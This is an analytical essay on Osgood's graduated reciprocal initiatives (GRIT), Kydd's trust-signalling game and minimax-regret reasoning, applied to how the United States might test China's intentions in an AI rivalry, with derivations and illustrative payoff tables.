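# Graduated reciprocal initiatives as a low-regret test of a rival's intentions in AI

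## What Osgood proposed and why

Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, is a strategy for winding down an arms race. One side takes small conciliatory steps on its own, announces each one beforehand, invites the other side to respond in some way, and takes larger steps if the response is good. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed it for the United States and the Soviet Union in an institute paper, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and then in a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). The United States and China now face a similar problem over artificial intelligence, since each can observe much of what the other does but much less of what it intends.

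### Two rivals who may both want safety

Suppose two states want only to be safe, and each buys weapons as a precaution. Each can see the other's weapons but not its motives, and most weapons useful for defense are also useful for attack. So each mistakes the other's precautions for threats and buys more weapons, leaving both less safe than before. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Booth and Wheeler, in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, link it to an uncertainty about other people that is present in all human relations and especially acute between states.

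Nuclear missiles made the dilemma worse because they left little time to check a suspicion. In December 1960 Samuel Beer, a professor of government at Harvard, told Tocsin, a student peace group, that each power needed to be able to strike at once with everything it had. According to The Harvard Crimson (1960), he said that defensive measures could therefore look like preparations for an attack and could drive a watchful enemy to strike first.

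Two sides that both want safety could stop if each knew what the other wanted. A rival's type is what it wants, which the other side cannot observe directly. A benign type prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side's cooperation, and a hostile type prefers the reverse. The political scientist Andrew Kydd bases his definition of trust on the same distinction, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* A benign rival may be unfriendly, arm heavily, spy and bluff, but it would still rather have both sides stop than gain an edge by cheating. Prior trust, written *t*, is the probability, before any step, that the rival is benign. A government that puts *t* at 0.3 thinks its rival is probably hostile but would not be shocked to find otherwise. The two types are a simplification, since governments contain factions and change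 hands, but they let us state precisely what one side is trying to find out.

### Osgood's diagnosis

Osgood thought that much of the trouble lay in how people think under threat. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), an essay for his old college's alumni magazine, he described a habit he called psycho-logic. People handle consistent statements more easily than inconsistent ones. For example, they produce "tall and strong" faster than "tall but weak". In foreign affairs, this habit leads them to see a conflict as one between a good "we" and a bad "they". They accept their own side sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, but are outraged when the enemy does the same. They also explain away evidence that does not fit. Osgood recalled that when the Soviet Union and China fell out in the 1960s, many Americans suspected a Communist trick. Stress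 makes these tendencies worse, because anxious people fall back on their strongest habits just when they need a new idea.

The essay does little to show that findings about how quickly people complete sentences apply to the conduct of a superpower. Osgood's practical idea, though, rests on more easily observed features of an arms race. Each side acts without asking the other's permission, each step pushes the opponent to respond, and technology and logistics limit the size of each step. Osgood proposed to keep these features and reverse only the direction. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that when he spoke to Tocsin in October of that year, he was optimistic because each side copied the other so readily. His working definition of a unilateral initiative was an activity that is peaceful in itself and gives the other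 side a model for something equivalent. His examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early warning system work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not mean to strike first.

### The rules

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six ground rules from the 1962 book. Osgood's later essay gives reasons for most of them, and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, summarizes the strategy in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023). In roughly the order in which an initiator would meet them, the main rules are these:

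1. Announce the policy. The initiator declares that it has begun a deliberate effort to reduce tension, and then announces each step some time before carrying it out. The announcement shapes how the rival interprets the step, and it makes a one-sided move less unsettling.
2. Take a step large enough for the rival to notice and too small to endanger the initiator's security. A large, abrupt opening also carries a risk of its own: the opponent may read it as a loss of confidence and push harder.
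3. Invite a response, but do not dictate it. At a time of high tension the other side will probably think that any specific demand asks too much. A demand also implies a threat if the rival refuses. Any response will do, provided that it has the same tension-reducing intent.
4. Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. The initiator decides how much risk it can bear when it makes the announcement, and does not reopen the question on the day.
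5. Continue for a considerable time without an answer. The steps stay at about the same level of risk. Osgood compared this to steady pounding on a nail, and admitted that it raised the hackles of most military men.
6. Meet a hostile act with a measured response, firm enough to show that the new policy is not weakness and mild enough to leave the way open for further progress.
7. Enlarge the steps that the rival answers.

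Osgood also wanted initiatives to range across different fields (cultural, scientific, economic, legal) and different parts of the world, and he didn't want the rival to be able to predict the next one before it was announced. He insisted on sincerity because both allies and enemies would soon notice its absence and react accordingly.

The fifth rule follows from his psychological theory. If people dismiss a good act by an opponent they think is bad as a trick, they will dismiss a single initiative. Only a series of initiatives, each carried out as announced, has much chance of being believed.

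The strategy could leave the initiator exposed if the rival accepts every concession and offers none in return. Osgood restated it as ten criteria in a 1980 article, and Sarah Bidgood, an arms control scholar, observes that these put much greater emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. The first four of the ten rules in his 1983 essay concern security. No initiative may reduce the initiator's capacity for unacceptable nuclear retaliation. None may cripple its ability to meet conventional aggression in kind, and the early steps should come in the regions of least tension. Risk may grow only in step with the reciprocation actually received. Initiatives should also vary in kind and place, so that they do not steadily weaken one position. On this view, nuclear weapons both deter attack and give a government enough security to take small risks elsewhere. The tenth rule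 is that steps should be as unambiguous and as open to verification as possible.

Osgood claimed that these rules keep relative risk roughly constant throughout. That is true of each step alone but not of all the steps together, because twenty unanswered withdrawals of one battalion leave the front twenty battalions short. Spreading the withdrawals around reduces the effect without removing it. The two floors in the first two rules limit the total loss, so an initiator without a secure deterrent, or an equivalent, cannot adopt the other rules and expect the same protection.

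### How GRIT differs from its neighbors

Osgood's contemporaries often confused initiatives with unilateral disarmament, in which one side gives up its weapons, or at least its nuclear ones, whatever the other side does. W. H. Ferry advocated unilateral disarmament in a letter to a Santa Barbara newspaper in January 1960. When Beer merely mentioned the idea to Tocsin, the audience hissed. The steps Beer favored would weaken America's capacity for aggression but leave its capacity to retaliate intact.

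In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. According to a review of Kydd's book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), such conditional play is one of the standard explanations of cooperation between states. If one side pulls back a battalion and the rival does nothing, a tit-for-tat player sends the battalion back, while Osgood's initiator leaves it withdrawn and makes another small move, probably somewhere else. GRIT also varies the size of the steps, whereas the standard game offers only two moves.

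A negotiated agreement, such as the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, binds both sides to terms they settle before either acts. In the months after the treaty, both governments announced cuts in their production of fissile material. Bunn points out that they consulted informally about these cuts but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. The cuts are much closer to what Osgood had in mind. He called GRIT "more like courtship than marriage", with each partner watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following.

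Confidence-building measures are harder to separate from GRIT. Burgess and Burgess (2023) describe them as a long series of steps by which both sides slowly regain each other's confidence. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, also set up in 1963, fits this description because both governments agreed to it, and neither gave up a weapon or made itself more vulnerable to get it. In GRIT, one side takes the first step alone and usually gives something up, even if only a little.

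### Conciliating and probing

Osgood's purpose was to change what the rival believed about the initiator. The Harvard Crimson's report of his 1961 talk describes steps that would create new images and prove peaceful intentions. As evidence, he said that editorial images of both countries in the press had changed markedly after a Soviet gesture over an American RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft and President Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 spy flights had ended. In the later essay he went further, arguing that an opponent's own voluntary act of reciprocating does the most to conciliate it. His account is much more about persuading the rival than about finding out its intentions.

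An initiator can also take the same steps to learn about a rival. An initiative, for either purpose, is one conciliatory step taken without a prior agreement and with an invitation to respond. It becomes a probe when the initiator judges it by what the response reveals about the rival's type, whatever else it achieves. If the rival ignores the initiative, the initiator has conciliated nobody but may have learned enough to justify the step.

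How much a government learns from a rival's silence depends on how likely a benign rival would have been to answer. Suppose the government starts with a 0.5 probability that its rival is benign, and that a benign rival would answer a given step 80 percent of the time and a hostile one 40 percent. After silence, the probability that the rival is benign falls to 0.25. But if a benign rival is so suspicious, for the reasons Osgood gave, that it would answer only 45 percent of the time, silence lowers the probability only to about 0.48. A government that abandons GRIT after one rebuff may therefore be mistaking disbelief for hostility. Repetition helps if it reduces the disbelief, so Osgood's persistence has some value even to a government that cares only about information.

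Other rules suit conciliation better than they suit testing a rival's intentions. Osgood wanted initiatives announced publicly, partly because world opinion would press the rival to respond. Hostile governments face that pressure too, so a response made for the sake of appearances is little evidence of a rival's preferences. He also accepted reciprocation in any form, which makes responding easy even for a rival that means harm. A test needs a response that a benign rival would be readier to give than a hostile one (theorists call such an act a costly signal), so an initiator might reasonably make a more specific request than Osgood advised. That would be less conciliatory, because a more specific request sounds more like a demand.

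### Objections

In *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 article in *Diogenes*, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz called the approach "a strategy in search of a theory". He thought unilateral pressure had played some part in bringing about the hotline and the test ban, and that it was premature to give the strategy up. But he believed its advocates assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union were growing alike, and that Moscow would therefore be willing and able to follow an American lead. He argued that two economies could come to demand the same goods and use the same methods of production while the states that ran them competed harder than before. He saw the Cold War as a conflict of national interests, not of wills.

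Horowitz also doubted that either government was free to act. He thought ideological rivalry had become too useful in American politics for Washington to behave as if it were over, and he supposed the same was true in Moscow. He expected workers in the arms industry to fear for their jobs. He also thought officials behaved irrationally under stress, and he doubted that a very rational policy could prevail among them. Osgood saw the same irrationality but concluded that only repeated deeds could overcome it. Neither man had much evidence about governments to settle the disagreement. Horowitz recommended beginning with bilateral agreements, because unilateral initiatives become more feasible once negotiations are under way.

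If he was right about interests, a conciliator has no misperception to correct and will be disappointed. The objection is weaker against probing, which does not assume that the rival is benign. But it is another reason to be cautious about interpreting silence, because a government may want to respond and be blocked by its own generals, voters or manufacturers.

Nicholas Wheeler, who co-wrote with Ken Booth on the security dilemma, raised a difficulty in 2018 that matters more for probing. Bidgood cites his observation that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which has been trustworthy so far will remain so on other issues, where the stakes and the temptation to act opportunistically are greater. A rival may keep its word about troop movements in a quiet region because breaking it would gain so little. Wheeler looks instead to personal contact between leaders. Hosking (2019), reviewing Wheeler's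 book *Trusting Enemies*, reports the claim that face-to-face bonding is essential to trust between states in conflict, but suggests that the background work of other officials mattered too. In another review, van de Wetering describes how leaders are supposed to sense, from what the other says and does in the room, whether the other's intent is aggressive or peaceful. This intuition might help with the large questions that small steps don't test, but it concerns one person, who may be good at pretending or may be out of office in a few years.

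Osgood's rules partly answer Wheeler because they raise the stakes gradually, which makes it safer to infer from the rival's conduct so far how it will behave at the next step. The difficulty remains, however, because at every stage the rival will have more to gain by cheating at the next step than it had when it cooperated earlier.

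## What an answered step reveals, according to formal models

A rival that means to cheat on a large matter later has good reason to behave well on a small one now. Andrew Kydd's formal model shows how much the small matter must be worth, compared with the large one, before good behavior counts as evidence of whether a rival is trustworthy. He set out the theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which uses Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War as its case, and developed it in a 2005 book. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

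### Kydd's two-round game

Two players play two rounds, simultaneously choosing in each whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows its own type but not the other's, and sees the other's first move before making its second. The first round represents a small step, and the second represents the larger matter that follows.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, ran this game in a laboratory. Their second-round payoffs, in dollars and rounded to thirds, were these:

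| Outcome | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The two types differ only in the top two rows. Both lose the same amount when the other side takes advantage of them. First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by the stake ratio, α, which is the stakes of the first step divided by those of what follows.

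In the second round, a hostile player always defects, because defecting earns it 1/3 more whatever the other player does. A benign player cooperates if it thinks the other player is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate too.

Whether players learn anything from the first round depends on the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. In a separating equilibrium, benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, so players can infer each other's type from the first move. In a pooling equilibrium, both types make the same first move, so players learn nothing about each other's type from it.

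### When cooperation identifies the benign type

The following derivation uses only the payoffs in the table and does not come from Kydd or from Yoder and Haynes. Suppose everyone expects benign players to cooperate in the first round and hostile players to defect.

A hostile player could pass itself off as benign by cooperating. This would cost it α/3 in the first round, whatever the other player did. In return, a benign opponent would trust it and cooperate in the second round, where the hostile player would defect and get 1 instead of 1/3. It meets a benign opponent with probability *t*, the prior trust, so its expected gain is 2*t*/3. It therefore defects at once if α/3 is at least 2*t*/3, that is, if

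α ≥ 2*t*.

A benign player has a different calculation. By cooperating in the first round it gains α/3 if the opponent is benign and loses α/3 if the opponent is hostile, for an expected loss of α(1 − 2*t*)/3. Its reward is mutual cooperation in the second round, again worth an extra 2/3 with probability *t*. For *t* below 1/2, it dares to cooperate if

α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

When *t* is 1/2 or more there is no upper limit, because cooperating pays on average even in the first round alone. Cooperation identifies the benign type only if α satisfies both conditions:

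| Prior trust, *t* | Smallest α at which hostile players defect | Largest α at which benign players cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | no limit |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | no limit |

At *t* = 1/3, the first step can matter anywhere from two-thirds as much to twice as much as what follows. At *t* = 0.1, it must matter between a fifth and a quarter as much.

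Yoder and Haynes list the predicted equilibrium for eighteen combinations of *t* and α, and the two conditions match their list. At *t* = 1/3, for example, they predict separation at α = 0.8 and α = 1 but not at 0.6 or below. Two combinations fall exactly on a limit, where one player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At *t* = 1/3 and α = 2 this is the benign player, and Yoder and Haynes list both types as defecting. At *t* = 1/2 and α = 1 it is the hostile player, and they list the case as separating.

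If α is above the window, neither type cooperates in either round, even when both players are benign. If α is below it, hostile players have a reason to become mimics, which answer small steps in kind to exploit a larger one later. When *t* is 1/2 or more, benign players will risk the second round without any new information, so every hostile player mimics and an answer reveals nothing. If a government thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is benign, a friendly answer to a minor initiative should not change that estimate.

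If hostile players always mimicked benign ones when *t* is below 1/2, an answer would leave trust unchanged, and benign players would refuse to cooperate in the second round. So hostile players mimic only some of the time. At *t* = 1/3 they can do so at most half the time, because any more mimicry would leave trust after an answer below the 50 percent that benign players need. An answer is then evidence of benign intent, but not proof. This result depends on hostile players holding back just often enough to keep answers believable, which may reasonably describe many players over many games but is less reassuring about one government making one decision.

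The game also has an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds, whatever the values of *t* and α. Kydd, and later Yoder and Haynes, set it aside as unrealistic because players who trust each other enough could do better. It is still one more reason why a benign rival might not answer an initiator's step.

### When the rival answers second

Yoder and Haynes give both players the same *t*, and they report that Kydd's main conclusions hold when the two values differ. Distinguishing the two beliefs still helps an initiator. A hostile rival gains from mimicry only if the initiator is benign, since a hostile initiator would not make itself vulnerable in the second round. The lower limit on α therefore depends on how much the rival trusts the initiator, and the upper limit depends on how much the initiator trusts the rival.

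This matters for GRIT because Osgood's rival sees the initiative before deciding whether to respond, rather than moving at the same time as the initiator. With the same payoffs, a hostile rival refuses if α, the importance of the step relative to what follows, is at least twice its trust in the initiator after seeing the step. If its trust starts at 0.3 and the step doesn't change that, it refuses when the step is at least 0.6 times as important as what follows. If the step convinces it completely that the initiator is benign, it refuses only when the step is at least twice as important as what follows, which never happens in a program whose steps are supposed to grow.

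An initiative may therefore reveal less about a rival's intentions the more successfully it conciliates the rival. A hostile rival that believes the initiator is peaceful knows that it would gain from deceiving the initiator.

### A decisive prize

Suppose the later matter is worth 20 times as much as the first step, so α is 0.05. In AI, the later matter might be a lead large enough to settle the rivalry, and the first step something like an exchange of safety information. A hostile rival then defects at once only if prior trust is 2.5 percent or less, and a benign one cooperates only if prior trust is at least about 2.4 percent. Cooperation therefore identifies the benign type only when prior trust is between about 2.4 and 2.5 percent. Above that range, a hostile rival has reason to mimic a benign one by cooperating at first.

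The ratio of 20 is an illustration, and a hostile rival may not count on a chance to take the prize. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a later round on those terms will come, the prize's expected value is only twice that of the step, and the rival mimics only when trust exceeds 25 percent. Mimicry depends on the prize the rival expects, so a rival that thinks a decisive lead in AI is unattainable, or that somebody else will get it, has less reason to behave well now for a later gain.

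### Would a ladder of rising stakes help?

If the gap between the first step and the last is large, the obvious remedy is to add more steps between them. Kydd argued that where trust is low, the players need only begin with smaller stakes, and that states that really seek security can find signals that reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, quotes Kydd's example of a trade treaty that reassures two states enough to sign a security treaty.

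Offensive realists disagree, holding that states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions and must therefore assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes describe the realists' reply to Kydd as a Goldilocks problem. A state that feels insecure will find any meaningful gesture too dangerous, and if it feels secure enough to make one, a hostile state in its position would usually do the same. On this view, the conditions for a credible signal rarely if ever occur.

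Kydd is right that the window never closes. But its width is 4*t*²/(1 − 2*t*), so it shrinks very fast as trust falls. It is 1.33 wide at *t* = 1/3, 0.05 wide at *t* = 0.1 and less than 0.003 wide at *t* = 0.025. No government can measure the stakes of withdrawing a battalion or relaxing an export rule that finely. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that the window shrinks, though they still think that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states, since a rational state couldn't ignore a signal that hostile states would not send. (Their laboratory subjects cooperated much less than the model predicts, especially when trust was low.)

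The deeper disagreement is about who sets α. In Kydd's model, the players can choose an opening step to suit the issue that follows. An initiator whose rival hopes for a decisive advantage can choose how large a step to take, but can't control how much that advantage would be worth.

Intermediate steps do not solve this problem. Suppose a ladder has stakes of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the initiator keeps climbing as long as the rival answers. A hostile rival can still accept a loss of 1/3 to answer the first step, then wait to defect. It also gains from mutual cooperation on the three middle rungs, which it would forgo by defecting early. With the same payoffs as before, it defects on the first rung only if trust is below about 1.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent without the middle rungs, so the extra steps make early answers slightly less informative.

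The informative step is more likely to come near the top, where a hostile rival has little left to gain by waiting. The rung worth 10 is half as important as the one worth 20, so a hostile rival would defect there if it thought there was at most a 25 percent chance that the initiator was benign. But the initiator has kept its word four times by then, so the rival probably trusts it much more than that. If so, the rival waits for the last rung. Even if it defects on the rung worth 10, the initiator discovers the hostility by losing something half as valuable as the prize it was trying to protect.

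A ladder also limits what the initiator can lose at each stage, and it can expose a hostile rival that is impatient, divided or unsure that the next step will ever come. These conditions are common in real governments, but the calculation above leaves them out because it assumes a single patient rival that expects the initiator to continue. If a rival exploits a small step, the initiator learns a great deal and loses little. But even after a rival has answered twenty small steps, the initiator knows rather little about how it would respond to a much larger twenty-first.

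### Rising rivals and ambiguous gestures

The model also leaves out changes in power, which Yoder argues make reassurance harder than Kydd's account implies. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its aims, because early aggression could provoke its stronger rival into cutting short its rise. It may behave quite differently later, as the constraints on it loosen. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which worked within American-led institutions. Some American observers pointed out that a China with hostile aims would have done the same to keep growing without opposition. They could therefore infer little about China's aims from its cooperation, and the United States hedged.

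Yoder's other two difficulties concern the gestures themselves. Most of the signals in the literature, such as cutting forces or forgoing an efficient weapon, make even a benign state more vulnerable to the state it is trying to reassure or to third parties. A benign state may therefore send only weak signals, which a hostile state can copy at little sacrifice. An initiator that gets a grudging answer may be dealing with a benign rival that has other enemies.

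It may also be unclear what a gesture is about. States can agree on some matters and clash on others, and they do not all care about the same ones. Yoder lists four possible motives for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. The United States can infer a lot from the claims about what China wants from it if the motive is control of shipping, but little if the motive is identity. A state with hostile aims on the issues its rival cares about will naturally claim some other motive. A state can also seem more hostile than it is. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarreled with Britain over issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered much more to Washington than to London, but the two turned out to be largely compatible on the wider issues that Britain cared about.

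So Kydd's inference from trade to security is weaker than it looks. If trade and security are largely unrelated, a rival that keeps a trade treaty reveals little about its intentions on security, whatever the value of α.

### Promising to reciprocate

An initiator can make an answer more likely by promising to reward it, but the answer may then reveal less about the rival's intentions. In the model presented in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (Haynes and Yoder, 2024), a state that reciprocates very reliably gives hostile rivals a strong incentive to cooperate too, so cooperation becomes weaker evidence of good intentions. Reciprocating less reliably makes cooperation better evidence, but the state forgoes the short-term cooperation it could have had from a hostile rival. This result contrasts with the usual view in international relations that tit-for-tat conduct both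 encourages cooperation and builds trust. The paper illustrates the trade-off with British foreign policy before the First World War.

Invented figures illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose an initiator starts with *t* = 0.5. If it firmly promises a larger step in return for an answer, 90 percent of benign rivals and 70 percent of hostile ones would respond. The chance of an answer is then 80 percent, but an answer raises *t* only to 0.56. If it promises nothing definite, 80 percent of benign rivals and 30 percent of hostile ones would respond. The chance of an answer falls to 55 percent, but an answer raises *t* to 0.73.

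Kydd's game gives the same result. If a coin toss decides whether any second-round cooperation follows a successful first round, both ends of the window fall by half. At *t* = 1/3, the window runs from 0.33 to 1 instead of from 0.67 to 2. A step with α = 0.5, which some hostile rivals would have copied under a firm promise of second-round cooperation, now identifies the benign type. However, half the benign pairs that identify each other gain nothing further after the first round.

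Osgood's rules have opposing effects on how much an answer reveals. Taking larger steps after a rival answers promises reciprocity, which encourages rivals to fake cooperation. But continuing with small steps for a considerable time without an answer weakens the link between answering and being rewarded, so a rival has less to gain by faking and its answers are better evidence of its intentions.

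An initiator that cares more about identifying a hostile rival than about getting its cooperation could go further. Yoder mentions two strategies for a state in relative decline. It can apply limited containment whatever the rival does, so that a hostile rival expects some opposition anyway and gains less by pretending to be benign. Or it can withdraw from a region and watch how the rival uses its new freedom. Containment conflicts with conciliation, since a benign rival also suffers from it. Withdrawal is closer to what Osgood had in mind, though a withdrawal large enough to remove a real constraint would probably break his rule against endangering the initiator's security.

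Mimicry may be harder than these models suggest, because a mimic has to know what to imitate. Most models assume that everyone agrees on which acts are cooperative, but Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty* considers cases where this depends on what the receiver wants. If neither side knows the other's preferences, a state that misrepresents itself may do so in the wrong direction, so in their model uncertainty on both sides encourages honest behavior. This supports Osgood's advice to invite a response without specifying it. A hostile rival can learn exactly what to fake from a precise request, but has to guess what the initiator values when the invitation is open. An open invitation loses this advantage when the initiator's wishes are already well known.

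### Four kinds of cost

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this literature to the question of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries might attack to prevent the United States from using AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every domain indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but think that fear of it could be dangerous anyway.

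A state can try to make its restraint credible by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts costs by when the state pays them and whether payment depends on what it does later:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
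| Sunk cost | At once | No | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets that a third party holds and returns |

Some of the examples come from the study of threats, in which states use these costs to show they are willing to fight. Reassurance is harder, and two problems make it harder still when one side may gain overwhelming power.

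Evidence about how a state behaves while other states constrain it may be a poor guide to how it would behave without those constraints. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Penalties also lose their force. A fine that would hurt today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made many times richer, and a damaged reputation matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. This is an extreme form of Yoder's point about rising states.

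The type-shift problem is that what a state wants may change. Standard models, including Kydd's, fix each player's type at the start. But governments change leaders, and leaders may discover new ambitions when dominance comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, the adversary refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a state with more than a 10 percent chance of turning aggressive fails to reassure its adversary, even if it has proved beyond doubt that it is restrained now.

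### Why up-front costs fail

Patell and Guest show that when the prize is dominance, a state cannot prove its restraint by making a sacrifice in advance, however large. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and that dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 110, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of dominance. Any sacrifice too large for the aggressive government would therefore be too large for the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state incurs them whatever it does later.

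In Kydd's game, a benign player could take a step that a hostile one would not, because mutual cooperation was worth more to the benign player. A flat payment, by contrast, costs both types the same, and in this case the aggressive type has more to gain by making it.

Penalties that depend on later conduct are more promising, mostly because they can keep the adversary safe. If breaking a pledge carried a penalty larger than 100, even an aggressive government would keep it. Both types would make the pledge, so the adversary would be safe but wouldn't learn which type it faced. The pledge could distinguish the two types only in the special case where an aggressive government feared leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it feared war. In practice, a penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest suggest housing American AI chips in a jurisdiction the United States has little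 control over and using them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. They admit that this is far outside normal policy and that placing enough chips there to deter a breach might be politically impossible.

They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees," which would make it difficult or impossible for a state to exploit an advantage at all, for example by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help. These would work regardless of the state's type. But reliable refusal is an unsolved technical problem, and an adversary would have to verify that the known systems have the claimed limits and that no secret systems exist.

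### From reassuring a rival to reading one

Patell and Guest write about the United States as the state trying to convince others, whereas an initiator using GRIT as a probe is trying to decide what to believe about its rival. Much of their argument still applies, since anything that makes American restraint hard for Beijing to believe also makes Chinese restraint hard for Washington to believe.

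The clearest lesson is that a rival's answer to an initiative is better evidence of its intentions if it gives up something only a hostile rival would miss. Funding a joint research center or hosting a summit is weak evidence, because a rival that hopes for dominance could do either as easily as a benign one. Letting inspectors see a facility that would be useful mainly for a surprise might qualify, provided that the rival has no other such facility. An answer that gives up a future option also helps the initiator even if it reveals nothing about the rival's intentions, because it reduces what a hostile rival could do.

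Other parts of the argument carry over less well. In Patell and Guest's hardest case, the state is certain to gain a decisive advantage and its only obstacle is a preventive war. Both assumptions give an aggressive state an enormous incentive to pretend to be peaceful. A rival that answers a small American initiative is usually not trying to avert a war, and it can't be sure that it will ever lead in AI, so it has less reason to pretend than the aggressive state in their model. Patell and Guest think that credible restraint becomes more feasible when adversaries have realistic doubts about what AI can do, who will achieve it and what the winner would want.

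Because of the type-shift problem, even a perfect probe reveals the intentions only of the government that answered it, under the balance of power at the time. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help, since it renews reassurances and gives some evidence that aims have not changed. Osgood's repeated steps could do the same, and the initiator would at least notice if its rival stopped answering.

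## When a small step is a low-regret choice

A small step can be worth taking even if the rival's response will reveal little, provided that the government loses little if the rival is hostile and the step leads to something valuable if the rival is benign. Both the loss and the missed gain can be measured as regret, which is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded, given the rival's true type. A government that holds back has no regret if the rival is hostile, but if the rival is benign, it loses everything that cooperation would have brought.

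In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a rule, now called minimax regret. The decision-maker works out the regret of each option against every type of rival, notes the largest, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the payoff from option *c* against a rival of type *s*, the rule is to choose the *c* that solves

min over *c* of max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)].

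The probabilities of the types do not appear in it.

### Choosing without agreed odds

Two officials can read the same intelligence, and one may put *t* at 0.1 while the other puts it at 0.7. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) argues that American debates about AI often rest on hidden assumptions of this kind, such as assumptions about whether China is racing to the technological frontier or concentrating on putting AI to wide use. It concludes that a strategy has to allow for several possible futures.

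Planners of power grids and flood defenses have a similar problem, and many of them use minimax regret, which they call Least Worst Regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains that the rule gives a public body a clear procedure to follow, without having to defend a probability that somebody will call biased. The rule also gives weight to the cases in which the decision makes a difference. A planner who minimizes the worst possible cost instead may make a choice based on one disaster that would be nearly as bad whatever anybody built.

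A government that minimizes its worst possible loss will always do nothing when facing a rival, because a hostile rival might exploit any concession. Savage called this approach "ultrapessimistic". *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski 2019) recounts his objection that in some cases no amount of experiment would change the decision. A government that took this approach would have no reason to test a rival's intentions with small concessions.

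The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that anyone is ever in a position where probabilities are unavailable, and thinks all the rules for choosing without them are terrible. Savage's later work gives him some support, because it showed that anyone whose choices satisfy certain plausible axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. But these arguments are about one person, and a government contains many people who each have a probability and can't agree on whose to use. It therefore has a reason to want a rule that works without one, though it should still check the result against a range of probabilities.

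### Three options against three rivals

The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the initiator's payoff, with its regret in parentheses. A reciprocator is a benign rival that answers the initiator's steps, an open refuser is a hostile rival that ignores every step, and a mimic waits for a larger step.

| Rival (illustrative payoffs) | Hold back | Climb a ladder of small steps, stopping when unanswered | Make a large concession at once |
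|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0 (10) | 9 (1) | 10 (0) |
| Open refuser | 0 (0) | −1 (1) | −20 (20) |
| Mimic | 0 (0) | −4 (4) | −20 (20) |
| Largest regret | 10 | 4 | 20 |

The ladder has the smallest maximum regret. Some other option does better against each of the three rivals, but never by more than 4. By Savage's definition, the ladder is therefore low-regret but not no-regret. Policy writers often use these terms more loosely. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, recommend "no-regret steps" as the first foundations of a strategy, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* covers only measures against AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.

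Now suppose the mimic does more damage before the initiator stops, and the ladder loses 12 instead of 4. Its largest regret is then 12, compared with 10 for holding back, so holding back is the better choice. In general, the ladder is better than holding back when the most it can lose is smaller than the most the initiator could have gained from a reciprocator. The choice therefore depends mainly on the loss at the rung a mimic would wait to exploit, and hardly at all on the loss at the first step.

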